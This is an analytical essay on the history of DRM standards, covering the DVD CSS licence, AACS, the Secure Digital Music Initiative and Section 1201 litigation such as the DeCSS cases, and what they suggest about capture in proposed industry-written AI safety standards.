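# Lessons from DRM Standards for Industry-Led AI Safety Standards

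## Background: copy protection, standards bodies and the 1998 law against circumvention

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that encrypts media and lets only approved devices or software open it, on the copyright owner's conditions. Since the mid-1990s, film studios, record labels, device makers and software companies have written technical standards for DRM. These standards bind many people who had no part in writing them, including rival manufacturers, security researchers and anyone who buys a disc. The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that the three companies plan a body to write safety standards for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and hope to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. DRM is a well-documented case of companies writing rules for other people, so it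 offers some evidence about what to expect.

### How a DRM system works

Any computer can copy a digital film perfectly, so DRM makes the copies useless rather than preventing copying. The basic method, described in Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020), is to encrypt the file and supply the key separately, in a licence that only one customer can use.

The publisher scrambles the film with a secret number, the content key. Without that key the file is unwatchable, so it does not matter who has a copy. In an online service, the customer's player requests a licence from a server. The licence contains the content key, encrypted for that customer, and a list of machine-readable conditions, such as that the film expires after twenty-four hours or plays on at most five devices. The player checks the conditions and unscrambles the film for as long as they hold. In PlayReady,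 Microsoft's DRM system, each licence contains exactly one content key and a set of policies. Microsoft's *License and Policies* requires the player to stop if it cannot meet a mandatory policy.

Encryption normally protects a message from an outsider. If Alice writes to Bob, Eve can intercept the message but can't read it without the key. The lawyer Wendy Seltzer (2010), in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, points out that in DRM Bob and Eve are the same person, because the customer who has paid to see the film is also the person the publisher wants to stop from copying it. Ordinary cryptographers can publish everything about a system except the keys, which lets outsiders check the design. A DRM designer has to hide both the key and the decrypted film inside a player in the customer's home. Seltzer thinks attackers have the long-run advantage, since far more people try to break these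 systems than to strengthen them.

Publishers therefore rely on contracts. A company that wants to make a player signs a licence with two sets of terms. Compliance rules set out what the player must and must not do with the film. Robustness rules set out how hard the player must be to tamper with. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules*, for example, list the parts of the system that need protection and how much each needs. Seltzer compared the agreements for several DRM systems and found almost the same robustness rules in all of them. The maker may not include switches, jumpers or circuit traces that a user could alter, must keep out debuggers (tools for watching a program as it runs), and must keep the system's secrets.

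The rules also extend beyond the player to the cable and the screen. Anyone could record the film from the television cable if it were sent unscrambled, so studios want that signal encrypted too, and they want the player to check through a digital handshake that the screen is approved.

### From a standard to a permission system

This equipment comes from different makers but has to work together. Customers already own televisions and computers, and few will buy a special machine for one studio's films. Seltzer recalls that in 2005 the film academy sent 6,000 limited-function DVD players to people voting on its awards. The limits annoyed the voters, and copies leaked anyway. A studio that wants a protected format to succeed has to agree on it with other studios, electronics companies and software developers, with antitrust lawyers present.

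Copy protection on videocassettes also depended on the recorder. The Macrovision system put a signal on the tape that a television did not display but that disrupted the circuits of the recorder making the copy and spoiled the result. Once manufacturers understood how this worked, they could design recorders that ignored the signal, so in 1998 Congress required new VHS recorders to respond to it.

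A manufacturer can implement most standards by reading the specification, but a company that wants to make a film player also needs a secret key, which the key holders give only to companies that sign the licence. The key holders can therefore control who uses the standard and attach terms that have little to do with copying, such as region codes, which stop a disc sold on one continent from playing on another. Seltzer remarks that a studio's licensees might be quietly grateful for such "legally sanctioned barriers to entry", because the licence also protects them from new competitors.

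Robustness rules are hardest on open-source developers, who publish their code so that users can read and change it, because the rules require a player that users can neither read nor change. Anderson sees two ways around this. The player can rely on trustworthy hardware to protect the secret or on a sealed, closed-source component that its maker patches whenever someone breaks it, but users cannot inspect either one.

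There is still a reasonable argument for licensing. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's noted that careless use can compromise even a strong method such as the RSA encryption algorithm, and that a licensing authority can make manufacturers use such methods carefully.

Unlike a DRM standard, an AI safety standard contains no secret key, so anyone could read it and follow it. If it shuts people out, it will be through something else, such as a law that makes compliance compulsory or a test that only some developers can afford.

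### The bodies that write standards

Nobody oversees standard-setting as a whole. Biddle (2017), in *No Standard for Standards*, describes a "bewildering variety of ways" in which technology standards come about. For DRM and AI, the most important differences are in who may take part and what a manufacturer needs before it can build a product.

Formal standards bodies have national or public recognition. Each country has a national body, which belongs to international organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Formal bodies produce most of the world's standards, including those for animal traps and salt, but according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, consortia now write most specifications in information technology.

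A consortium is a private group, usually of companies, that writes specifications under rules its members set. Some consortia let any organisation join for a fee and let anyone read and build from their specifications, which makes them open in a strong sense. The best-known example is the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the specifications for web pages. Other consortia admit only their founding firms. The word "open" has no settled meaning, and Biddle writes in his chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Technical Standardization Law* that many important standards in computing and communications are arguably not open at all.

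A licensing body owns or manages the patents, secrets and keys that a product needs, and licenses them by contract. Its licensees are customers who may be able to lobby it but generally have no vote on the terms. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the scrambling system on DVDs, is one example. Sometimes a single company fills this role. Microsoft edits and publishes the *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)*, which apply to every finished PlayReady product on the market.

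One DRM system can involve several of these bodies at once, which makes it easy to misjudge how open the system is. For example, DASH-IF, an industry forum for streaming video, publishes public guidelines with a common model of how a player requests a licence. But whether the player receives one depends on a private agreement with the DRM vendor.

### Capture, and the two directions it can take

Capture means that a rule-making process comes to serve some or all of the firms it governs at the expense of the public or rivals. Members of a standards body can shut out rivals and users by writing terms that outsiders cannot meet or are not allowed to question. They can also weaken the duties that the standard places on themselves.

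A standard that excludes people tends to be strict, and its authors can present every extra requirement as a gain in security. A standard that spares its authors from burdensome duties tends to be vague or undemanding. Strictness is therefore poor evidence that a standards body is free of capture. The two kinds of capture also need different remedies. Letting more competitors vote may stop a body from excluding them, but it does little about weak requirements if all the competitors want them weak.

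DRM standards mainly placed duties on people other than those who wrote them. Studios wrote terms for device makers, who passed the restrictions on to customers. AI developers writing a safety standard would, at least at first, be setting duties for themselves, so the DRM record is more directly relevant to the risk that a standard shuts others out than to the risk that it is too weak.

Every firm in a standards meeting has interests, and a rule can benefit the firms that wrote it while still serving its stated purpose, so self-interest alone does not prove capture. It is harder to establish whether the rule restricts outsiders more than that purpose requires. People still disagree about this in the case of DRM. Some legal scholars consider the loss of a few marginal lawful uses acceptable in exchange for stronger copyright protection. Seltzer answers that the loss of independent development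 is a separate harm, which would remain even if a DRM system could accommodate every lawful use.

### Section 1201

A private licence binds only those who sign it, so a company could decline to sign, work out how a protected format functions and sell a rival player. Copyright law did not prevent this. Connectix studied the software inside Sony's PlayStation and built a program that played the same games on a personal computer. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that copyright gives Sony no monopoly over the devices that play its games. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts such players for any work behind a technical lock.

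The 1998 law stems from the Copyright Treaty of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which governments adopted in Geneva on 20 December 1996. Article 11 obliges member states to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention, which means getting past a DRM system without the rights holder's permission. The obligation covers measures that restrict acts which neither the author nor the law permits, so a country could let people circumvent a DRM system for a lawful purpose. Congress chose a broader ban. European countries and others also passed laws based on the treaty, and both Anderson and Seltzer describe the entertainment industries as the lobby behind this legislation.

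Section 1201, as it stands in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, prohibits circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits making, importing, offering or supplying a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercial use otherwise, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. The ban on tools covers those that defeat copy controls as well as access controls, but Section 1201 leaves the act of getting past a copy control to ordinary infringement law.

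Even weak scrambling can meet the "effectively" requirement, because a measure qualifies if, in ordinary operation, it requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before the work will open. The owner's authority matters even more, because American courts have let owners attach conditions to it. A customer who buys a film has authority to watch it only on a licensed player. Seltzer concludes that the licence terms become, in effect, public law for that work, although no legislature voted on them. The section does not require manufacturers to support any particular protection system, apart from the rule on video recorders. In that rule, Congress also barred copyright owners from using the signal to stop people copying ordinary free broadcasts.

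Section 1201 leaves defences to copyright infringement untouched, including fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses such as criticism and teaching. But a claim under section 1201 does not depend on infringement, as the Federal Register's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2017) confirms. A teacher who breaks a digital lock to show a short clip may therefore be liable for breaking the lock even if showing the clip is fair use.

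Congress wrote several exceptions into the text, and three of them concern people who study or build technology.

- **Interoperability.** Someone with the right to use a computer program may circumvent its protection to find the elements needed to make an independently written program work with it. She may share what she learns for that purpose only. A federal court held in 2000 that the exception covers computer programs and not films, and Seltzer judges it useless as a shield for makers of independent media players.
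- **Encryption research.** A researcher may circumvent a lock on a published work if she obtained her copy lawfully, if the act is necessary, if she breaks no other law and if she first made a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts then consider her training or employment in the field, how she published the results, and whether and when she told the copyright owner.
- **Security testing.** A tester may look for flaws in a computer or network with the authorisation of its owner or operator. Courts ask whether she used the results solely for the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer.

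Each exception is narrower than its name suggests. To qualify for the one on encryption research, a researcher must approach the company whose product she expects to criticise. Her credentials also count, which puts amateurs at a disadvantage. Neither research exception applies if the work breaches another statute, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking.

A rulemaking every three years addresses needs that Congress did not foresee. The Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, decides whether the ban is hurting people's lawful use of a particular class of works, and can lift it for that class until the next round. Congress delayed the ban on circumvention itself by two years to leave time for the first decision. The Librarian has since granted exemptions for security research, among others. An exemption covers only the act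 of circumvention and is no defence to a charge of supplying tools, so a person who has one may find that nobody can legally sell her the tools she needs.

The penalties are heavy enough to discourage people who would probably win in court. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device instead of proving a loss. A wilful violation for commercial gain carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence, and both maximums double for a repeat offence. Congress asked for one early report, on encryption research, within a year of enactment. The first comprehensive public study of the whole section appeared almost twenty years after enactment, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201* (2017).

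### What to look for in each case

Three outcomes show whom a DRM standard served. One is how open the specification is, meaning who can read it and whether reading it is enough to build a working product. For example, the company behind HDCP, the encryption on the cable between a player and a screen, has put its specification on its website, but a manufacturer still needs licensed keys.

Another is whether outsiders are free to test the protection and publish their findings without the consent of the companies behind it. A close parallel in AI is the third-party evaluator, who tests a system without working for its developer.

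The last is what users may do with media they have lawfully bought or rented, compared with what copyright law alone would allow. DRM inherently prevents some uses that the law would permit. Burk (2005), in *Legal and Technical Standards in Digital Rights Management Technology*, explains that a programmer cannot write a court's complex judgements into a DRM system, so the system applies a fixed rule where a judge deciding fair use would look at the circumstances. These restrictions now reach well beyond films and music, because manufacturers put technical locks on the software inside ordinary products. Smith, testifying to the Senate for the Copyright Office in 2020, said that section 1201 had come to affect activities as remote from copyright as tractor repair and access to personal data in medical devices.

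## 1996 to 2010: the DVD licence and its successor

DVD protection combined encryption, a private licence and, from 1998, section 1201. Film studios, electronics manufacturers and computer companies agreed in 1996 on how to protect the discs, two years before Congress passed the law that came to enforce their agreement.

### What each industry wanted

Computer and electronics companies had set up a technical working group to decide how data would be laid out on the new disc. According to the programmer Douglas Crockford, who attended a later meeting, the studios then joined and said they would reject DVD unless it had copy protection (*CPTWG 84*, 2004).

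The studios first wanted a law. In spring 1996 their trade association and the electronics manufacturers' association showed the computer industry a joint proposal to require every device that could record films digitally to look for copy-control information and obey it. *Technical Protection Measures* (Marks and Turnbull, 1999) gives an insider account of the proposal, as Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner and Turnbull represented Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic products. The computer companies unanimously refused. They did not want government designing computers, and they thought the scheme would cripple their products while protecting very little.

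The three industries then formed two groups. One discussed policy and made no progress. The other, the Copy Protection Technical Working Group (CPTWG), met almost weekly from May to mid-July 1996. The computer companies insisted on encryption because a scrambled film stays scrambled until someone deliberately unscrambles it, so a computer maker that did not want to handle films could ignore the system. Electronics manufacturers resisted at first because of the cost. Matsushita and Toshiba then proposed a method designed for DVD, with a licence that would impose the copying rules. Computer engineers found that a standard PC would need nearly all its processing power to unscramble a film, so several companies signed confidentiality agreements, studied the design and adapted it into the Content Scramble System (CSS).

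The studios gave up the law they had sought and settled for protection that would "keep honest people honest" without stopping professional pirates. They also accepted software players and unprotected connections to computer monitors. The electronics companies accepted encryption. The computer companies avoided a duty to screen all incoming data in exchange for accepting tamper-resistance rules, which the Intel lawyer Moradzadeh called "somewhat burdensome" in *Licensing Requirements for the CSS DVD Copy Protection Method*.

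Anyone could attend the CPTWG's monthly meetings and propose a presentation, and by 1999 the meetings drew 125 to 150 people. But the group had no power to adopt anything, and only companies that had signed confidentiality agreements saw the CSS design. Matsushita wrote and issued the first licences, and the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) took over licensing in 1999. A CPTWG subgroup took up broadcast television in 2002.

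The association's certificate of incorporation set out a board of twelve, with five seats for studios, three for electronics manufacturers, three for computer manufacturers and one for an at-large director, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's findings in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (2009). No single industry had a majority, but the certificate reserved no seat for consumers, libraries or security researchers. The board's work was also hard for outsiders to follow. The association had already put its directors under a gag order when it missed its own deadline for choosing a watermark (a hidden mark in the picture that carries copying instructions), according to CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline*.

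### Three kinds of key

CSS scrambles the film with a title key and scrambles the title key with a disc key. Each licensed player maker receives a player key to hide in its product, and the disc carries many copies of the disc key, each scrambled with a different player key. A licensed player uses its key to recover the disc key, then the title key, then the film. In a computer, the disc drive and the player software must also complete a digital handshake before the drive releases the film.

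Each key is 40 binary digits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion values, but a computer can try keys very quickly. Each extra digit doubles the number of values to try, so a 128-digit key, the usual length in later systems, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. The designers had reasons to keep the system light. Ordinary PCs had to unscramble films in real time, and American rules at the time restricted the export of stronger encryption.

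The designers also kept the scrambling method secret, so CSS did not get the outside review that ordinary cryptography relies on. After the method became public in 1999, cryptographers soon found flaws that reduced the search for a key to far fewer than a trillion attempts.

Secrecy was also fragile because every player contained the secret. Marks and Turnbull, writing a few months after the break, blamed it on one insecurely designed software player. The studios could not solve the problem by leaving that company's key off future discs, because anyone who knew the method could work out the other player keys.

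### What the licence added to copyright

A manufacturer that wanted player keys had to sign a standard agreement. In 1997 the full licence cost one million yen, about $10,000, for each of up to twelve kinds of product. It required secrecy measures such as locked rooms and set damages of $1 million for a material breach. A cheaper licence gave a company the same technical materials but no guaranteed place in discussions about changing them. The studios could sue directly to stop a licensee's product. By 2009 more than 300 companies had signed.

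Several of the terms went further than copyright law:

- **Copying.** A player could not let its user save an unscrambled film, even to watch it later from a hard drive. Copyright law is more flexible. In 1984, in a case that Universal had brought against Sony, the Supreme Court held that makers of video recorders were not liable for home taping of television.
- **Region codes.** The licence divided the world into six regions, and a player could show only discs coded for its own. Studios often released a film months apart in different countries, and different companies might own the rights in each. Copyright law does not stop someone from watching at home a disc she bought abroad. Computer makers objected that they could not know where a machine would be sold, so the negotiators let buyers reset the region a limited number of times.
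- **Connections.** At first the licence banned digital video outputs entirely, because the industries had not agreed on a way to protect them.

The DVD format also lets a disc disable the fast-forward button to make viewers sit through a copyright warning or, on some discs, advertisements. The CSS design rules in Moradzadeh's guide don't include this feature. But a rival who wanted to sell a player that ignored the command still needed CSS keys to play most films, so the licence limited who could sell such a player.

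The rules were especially restrictive for Linux, a free, open-source operating system. According to Moradzadeh's summary, software players had to hide the keys and the scrambling method even from someone taking the program apart, which a player with published code could not do. The licence did allow Linux players that kept the protected parts closed, and by 2000 two licensees planned to release Linux players. But Linux users could not lawfully write their own player and share it.

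### DeCSS and the ban on tools

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed Windows player and found the method and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambles a DVD and saves the film as an ordinary file. Hundreds of websites soon carried it, including one belonging to Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers. He posted the program with an article about how its creators had broken CSS.

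Eight studios sued Corley and two others under section 1201. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the studios on every point.

The defendants had first argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively" control access. Kaplan replied that this reading would protect only locks that nobody could break, which do not need legal protection. Their main defence was that Johansen had written DeCSS to help build a Linux player. Kaplan held that Johansen's motive did not matter, because the law bans offering a tool whose purpose is to get past a lock.

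He also found that the exceptions did not apply. The interoperability exception did not cover Corley because he had merely copied DeCSS from elsewhere, and because posting it to the world was not sharing it "solely" for interoperability. The encryption research exception did not cover him because he was not doing such research and had not asked the studios for permission.

Kaplan did not believe that Johansen's only aim was a Linux player, and noted that DeCSS ran on Windows. Johansen explained that this was because Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that the record suggested he was trying to develop a Linux player, but this did not change the outcome. The court accepted that computer code is speech but said that Congress could regulate what code does. It upheld an order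 that barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to sites that posted it.

Norway had not yet passed a law like section 1201, and an Oslo court acquitted Johansen in January 2003. An appeal court upheld the acquittal that December.

DVD CCA also sued in California, accusing people who had posted DeCSS of misusing a trade secret. It had to show that it had guarded the secret, and Hoy (2000), in *Reply Declaration of John J. Hoy*, told the court about the "stringent measures" that it and its predecessor had taken. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that an order against publication could be consistent with free speech if the trade-secret claim was sound, and sent the case back. In February 2004 the lower appeal court found no basis for an order, because so many people had already seen the information that it was probably no longer a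 secret. Unlike trade-secret protection, section 1201's ban on tools still applies after everyone knows how the copy protection works.

321 Studios sold DVD X Copy, a program for copying DVDs, through large retailers. In April 2002 it asked a federal court in California to declare the program lawful. The court ruled in February 2004 that buying a DVD did not authorize the customer to unscramble it outside a licensed player, and that customers' lawful uses of the program did not excuse the company for selling it. 321 Studios closed later that year.

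### What the courts said about fair use

The courts decided that fair use was not a defence to the studios' claims, because nobody had accused the makers of these tools of infringement. They did not decide that copying a DVD for a good purpose is illegal.

Kaplan acknowledged that a professor who wanted to put scenes from two films on one disc for a lecture would find this difficult or impossible without circumventing CSS. He concluded that Congress had knowingly left people without technical skill in that position, and that it was up to Congress to remedy it. His example is hard to reconcile with Marks and Turnbull's statement, less than a year earlier, that technical protection had not prevented fair use.

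The appeal judges were less sympathetic, finding the evidence of harm to fair users scanty. They said fair use does not guarantee copying by a person's preferred method, and that someone who needed a clip could point a camcorder at the screen. They did not decide whether the Constitution protects fair use, because Corley did not claim to be making fair use of anything.

In the 2009 RealDVD case, Judge Marilyn Patel wrote that storing a backup of one's own DVD on one's own computer may well be fair use, but that federal law still bans making a tool to do it.

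### Licensees that built copying machines

RealNetworks, which had long licensed films and music from their owners, signed the CSS licence in August 2007 and paid about $30,000. Its program, RealDVD, saved a DVD to the customer's computer and added further encryption to stop the copy from spreading. RealNetworks asked a court to declare the program lawful, and the studios sued on the same day.

The judge's account of the licence is some of the best evidence of how open CSS was. Applicants could read the general procedures on DVD CCA's website, but they could not negotiate any term and received the technical specifications only after signing. The licence also required them to follow the specifications, including any changes the association made later.

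On 11 August 2009 Patel barred RealNetworks from distributing the program. She found that CSS was designed to let a film play only from the physical disc, and that RealDVD got around this. RealNetworks also argued that the studios were acting as a cartel by using the common licence to block copying products, but Patel dismissed that claim in January 2010. In March the company settled, agreed to stop selling RealDVD and paid the studios $4.5 million for legal costs.

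Kaleidescape sold an expensive home system that, according to Courthouse News, could copy and organise thousands of DVDs and play them without the discs. DVD CCA sued for breach of contract rather than under section 1201. Kaleidescape won at trial because the court found that the "General Specifications", the document containing the relevant rules, was not part of the licence. Loeb & Loeb's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc* (2009) reports that the appeal court reversed this and held the company to the document even though the licence did not specifically mention it. The trial court then had to decide whether Kaleidescape had broken the rules and should stop selling the system.

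Both companies had joined the system, paid for it and kept its secrets, but the result was much the same as for Corley and 321 Studios, who had done none of these things. A licensee could win acceptance for a new kind of product only by persuading a board on which the studios held the most seats.

### AACS, with a published design and keys that could expire

In 2004 Disney, Warner Bros., IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba founded a body to protect high-definition discs. Its Advanced Access Content System (AACS) covered HD DVD and Blu-ray, competing formats that reached shops in 2006.

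The designers corrected the best-known faults of CSS. They replaced its secret encryption method with 128-bit AES, a public standard that cryptographers had tested for years. They published the specification in April 2005 and made it possible to revoke keys. Each player holds its own set of keys, and each disc carries a block of data from which every approved player can calculate what it needs to unlock the film. If someone extracts the keys from one player, the licensing body can change the block on future discs so that those keys cannot unlock them.

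Publication made AACS easier to study. But a manufacturer still needed a licence and secret keys, and HDCP or a similar system had to protect the film on its way to the screen, so open-source developers were no better off than before. The companies had also planned "managed copy", a feature that would let customers make authorised copies, but the discs went on sale under an interim licence that left it out. The final licence did not appear until 2009.

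*Loser*, an article in the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum, predicted early on that this second attempt to protect discs would fail like the first. In December 2006 a programmer calling himself muslix64 released a program that could unscramble HD DVDs if the user supplied the right keys. Members of an online forum soon found keys in the memory of software players, and in February 2007 one of them found a single key that worked for all the discs then on sale. They could do this without breaking AES because a player running on a customer's own computer had to use its keys there, where the customer could find them. Seltzer identified this weakness in all DRM.

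In April 2007 the licensing body's lawyers began demanding that websites and hosting companies such as Google remove the key. They argued that publishing the key, a string of 32 characters, broke the ban on circumvention tools. Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, began deleting posts that contained it. On 1 May Digg's users flooded the site with the key until its founder, Kevin Rose, announced that Digg would stop deleting it. The demands brought the key to many people who had never heard of AACS.

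The licensing body then revoked the exposed keys. Owners of the affected software players had to install an update or lose the ability to play new discs, although most of them had done nothing wrong. In May, about a week before the first discs with the new protection reached shops, people reported finding the replacement key. Revocation let the licensing body repair the system, but each repair inconvenienced paying customers and lasted only until the next leak.

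### Did the films depend on the protection?

The studios' main defence of all this is that without protection there would have been no films on DVD. DVD CCA says that creating CSS and the association "opened the door" to high-quality DVD movies. Crockford's memory of the negotiations supports this, as do Marks and Turnbull. The studios' threat to withhold films was also believable, because electronics companies had players ready to sell and needed films. The studios began releasing DVDs in 1997, after they had the licence, and encrypted all or most of them.

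This is good evidence that the studios held out for protection in 1996, but weaker evidence that they needed it. If the DVD business had depended on CSS staying unbroken, the release of DeCSS in 1999 should have badly damaged it. But by the 2000 trial, the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States and were adding over 40 a month. In 2007, they took about $12.5 billion from DVD sales and $2 billion from rental outlets.

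The protection may still have worked as a nuisance backed by law, which is all its designers promised. DeCSS stayed illegal to distribute, the courts drove products like DVD X Copy off the shelves, and most customers may never have looked for a copying program. The studios might also have earned more without DeCSS. Kaplan thought they had already suffered serious harm, although the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS to unscramble a particular film and then sending it over the internet. The sales figures therefore show that the market could survive broken copy protection, but not whether the studios would have released films with neither copy protection nor a law to back it.

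The studios had been too pessimistic about copying before. Universal lost its case against the video recorder in 1984, and by 2000 home video brought in about 40 per cent of Warner Brothers' income from distributing films. Marks and Turnbull answer that tape is a poor comparison, because tape loses quality with each successive copy, while a digital copy is perfect.

It is also unclear how much copying CSS itself prevented. Corley's experts testified that CSS did not stop anyone from making an exact copy of a disc, still scrambled, that would play normally. The studios' experts replied that licensed players were not allowed to copy films to a hard drive, but did not explain what prevented them from doing so. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found the record largely unclear on this point, though it accepted that some safeguard, in CSS or in the licensed equipment, made it hard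 to turn a DVD into a file small enough to send.

On balance, the studios' argument justifies some protection at launch, and perhaps a ban on players that release unscrambled films. It does not justify hiding the specifications from companies until they had signed the licence, since AACS later operated with a published design. Nor does it explain region codes, which Marks and Turnbull say the studios wanted in order to protect release dates and territorial distribution rights.

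## 1998 to 2009: the Secure Digital Music Initiative and the end of protected music downloads

The film studios could bargain in 1996 because they had not yet released any films on DVD, but the record labels had already sold billions of unencrypted compact discs. By 1998 anyone with a computer could copy a CD track into an MP3, a compressed file small enough to send over the internet, and no licence or key controlled what people did with the file.

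The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade association, first went to court to stop Diamond Multimedia from shipping the Rio, a portable MP3 player, but failed to get an injunction. The association then brought music and technology companies together on 15 December 1998 to form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that would write a common specification for protected music (Levy 2000, *Method to Their Madness*).

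### Who joined

SDMI had more than 100 members by June 1999, when it registered with the US antitrust authorities. Registration could limit a rival that won an antitrust suit to its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. The member list in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) includes the five largest labels, Microsoft, AOL, AT&T and most of the big electronics makers. It also includes Diamond, musicians' unions, royalty societies and a retailers' association, but no consumer group.

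SDMI admitted companies that had "significant direct activity" in digital music, accepted its terms and paid a fee. Levy puts the fee at $10,000, while Salon's *Whatever happened to SDMI?* gives annual dues of $20,000. Groups representing authors, performers and publishers could attend meetings if they sat on an advisory council. Critics complained that these rules excluded consumers, independent musicians and small labels. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist whose team tested SDMI's technology, called the initiative "somewhat secretive" in a draft paper with colleagues (Felten 2001).

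Levy accepted that SDMI looked like a cartel but thought it might help competition, because members could pool research while still developing rival products.

### How a watermark would control a player

SDMI appointed Leonardo Chiariglione, the engineer behind the standards group that had produced MP3, as its executive director. His memoir, *Opening Content Protection*, describes a first meeting in Los Angeles in February 1999 with over 300 participants, then meetings every two weeks. By June, SDMI had a specification for portable players. Chiariglione calls it closer to a list of requirements than a standard, since it specified how secure a player must be but not how the player should decode music. Two approved players might therefore be unable to play each other's files.

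The members also had to decide how to treat the unprotected music people already owned. They agreed that the restrictions would apply only to new releases, so players needed a way to tell new music from old. SDMI chose an audio watermark, a change to the sound too slight for a listener to notice.

In Phase I, labels would add a "robust" watermark to new releases, one that survives compression into a format such as MP3. Players would still accept all files, including pirated ones. In Phase II, the watermark would trigger a prompt for owners to upgrade their software, and upgraded players would refuse some files. Chiariglione explains how players could use a second, "fragile" watermark, which compression destroys, to identify these files. If a player detected the robust mark without the fragile one, it would treat the file as a new song compressed without permission. If it detected neither,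 it would treat the song as old and play it.

According to Levy, the Phase II plan also let a customer make four copies at a time from an original, one for the computer and three for portable devices, but did not allow transfers over the internet. The four-copy limit came from SDMI, not copyright law.

A watermark restricts only players that check for it. Without CSS keys, a manufacturer could not make a player that showed most films, but it could ignore SDMI and still sell one that played every CD and MP3. SDMI therefore depended on device makers choosing to sell a less capable product.

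### Who would bear the cost

The labels wanted near-perfect protection and were prepared to wait for it. Electronics companies thought perfect protection was impossible and, according to Levy, wanted to start selling players with enough protection to deter casual copying. These companies would have to build the detector and explain to customers why a song would not play. One SDMI member complained in Stereophile's *SDMI Efforts in Disarray?* that the system offered consumers no added benefit and made the labels' security problem the customers' problem.

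The device makers also disagreed among themselves. Sony, which owned both a record label and an electronics business, pushed for a quick decision. Diamond and other small companies, which were already selling MP3 players or about to, gained from delay. Philips, RCA, Toshiba and Creative Labs, all members or affiliates of members, announced MP3 players without copy protection. Each company had reason to fear that customers would choose a competitor's unrestricted player over its own restricted one.

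Software companies had their own protected formats to sell, and a common format would have made those less valuable. Chiariglione argued in June 1999 that protected music should play on any device, as MP3 did, and says he fought with most of the labels, electronics firms and computer firms at the meeting. He suspected that a large label might prefer a "walled garden" that newcomers could not afford to enter. Levy defends the members' choice not to adopt a common format, arguing that competition between formats encourages innovation and avoids locking everyone into an inferior one. But that choice left customers with players that had only MP3 in common.

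SDMI missed its target of having standards ready for the 1999 Christmas season. It chose Verance, the successor to two SDMI members, Aris and Solana, as the sole supplier of the Phase I watermark, but did not sign the contract until 6 December. The big labels took their own licences only in March 2000. Critics noted that the members choosing a technology often held patents on it. Stereophile's *SDMI Director Chiariglione Calls it Quits* reports that SDMI also delayed DVD-Audio, a high-quality disc format, long enough for a rival format to get hundreds of titles into shops first.

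### The public challenge of September 2000

SDMI asked for Phase II proposals in February 2000 and had a shortlist by September. It then invited the public to try to break the candidates between 15 September and 8 October. Felten and eight colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory took part. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) describes the set-up and the team's findings.

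Four of the six technologies were watermarks. For each one, SDMI supplied three two-minute music files: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. Entrants had to make the mark in the third file undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They sent their attempts to an online checker, which SDMI called an oracle, to learn whether they had passed. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked or release the software that added and detected them.

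The other two technologies were designed to stop people from compiling their own discs from songs on different albums. The oracle for one of them rejected even the correct examples SDMI had supplied, and SDMI did not repair it after the team reported the fault. For the other, SDMI provided an oracle but no music to study.

SDMI offered $10,000 for success, but a winner had to sign a confidentiality agreement and give up the right to discuss the findings. The Princeton team declined the money so that it could publish. Every entrant also had to accept a click-through agreement that allowed use of the files only during the three-week challenge.

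The team reported that it had defeated all four watermarks and that SDMI's oracles had confirmed this by email. It used standard signal-processing methods to compare marked and unmarked copies of a song, infer how the mark changed it, and then remove or disturb the mark. For one watermark, it found a similar scheme described in an Aris patent. The team did not claim to have broken the other two technologies, but it was confident that it could with a working device.

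SDMI disputed this. According to HITS Daily Double, SDMI announced that only two of 447 submissions had succeeded, both against the same technology, and that all five technologies were still under consideration. Chiariglione later wrote that entrants had broken two of the five and collected the reward.

Much of the disagreement concerned sound quality. After the challenge closed, SDMI had expert listeners, known as "golden ears", judge whether an attack had damaged the music. Craver and colleagues say that both of their attacks on one watermark passed this test, but acknowledge that debate remained about the others. These may have been the two successes that SDMI announced, though that is hard to reconcile with Chiariglione's memory of paying the winners.

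Even on SDMI's count, the result was bad for the watermarks. The entrants had only three weeks and, as the Princeton team pointed out, less information than a real copier, who could buy a player and examine it. Many listeners had also already accepted the lower sound quality of MP3, so an attack whose damage only an expert could hear might have been good enough. Even if every attack had failed, then, the challenge would have been weak evidence that the watermarks were secure. According to Chiariglione, the golden ears could also hear all of the proposed technologies, which was a problem for SDMI itself.

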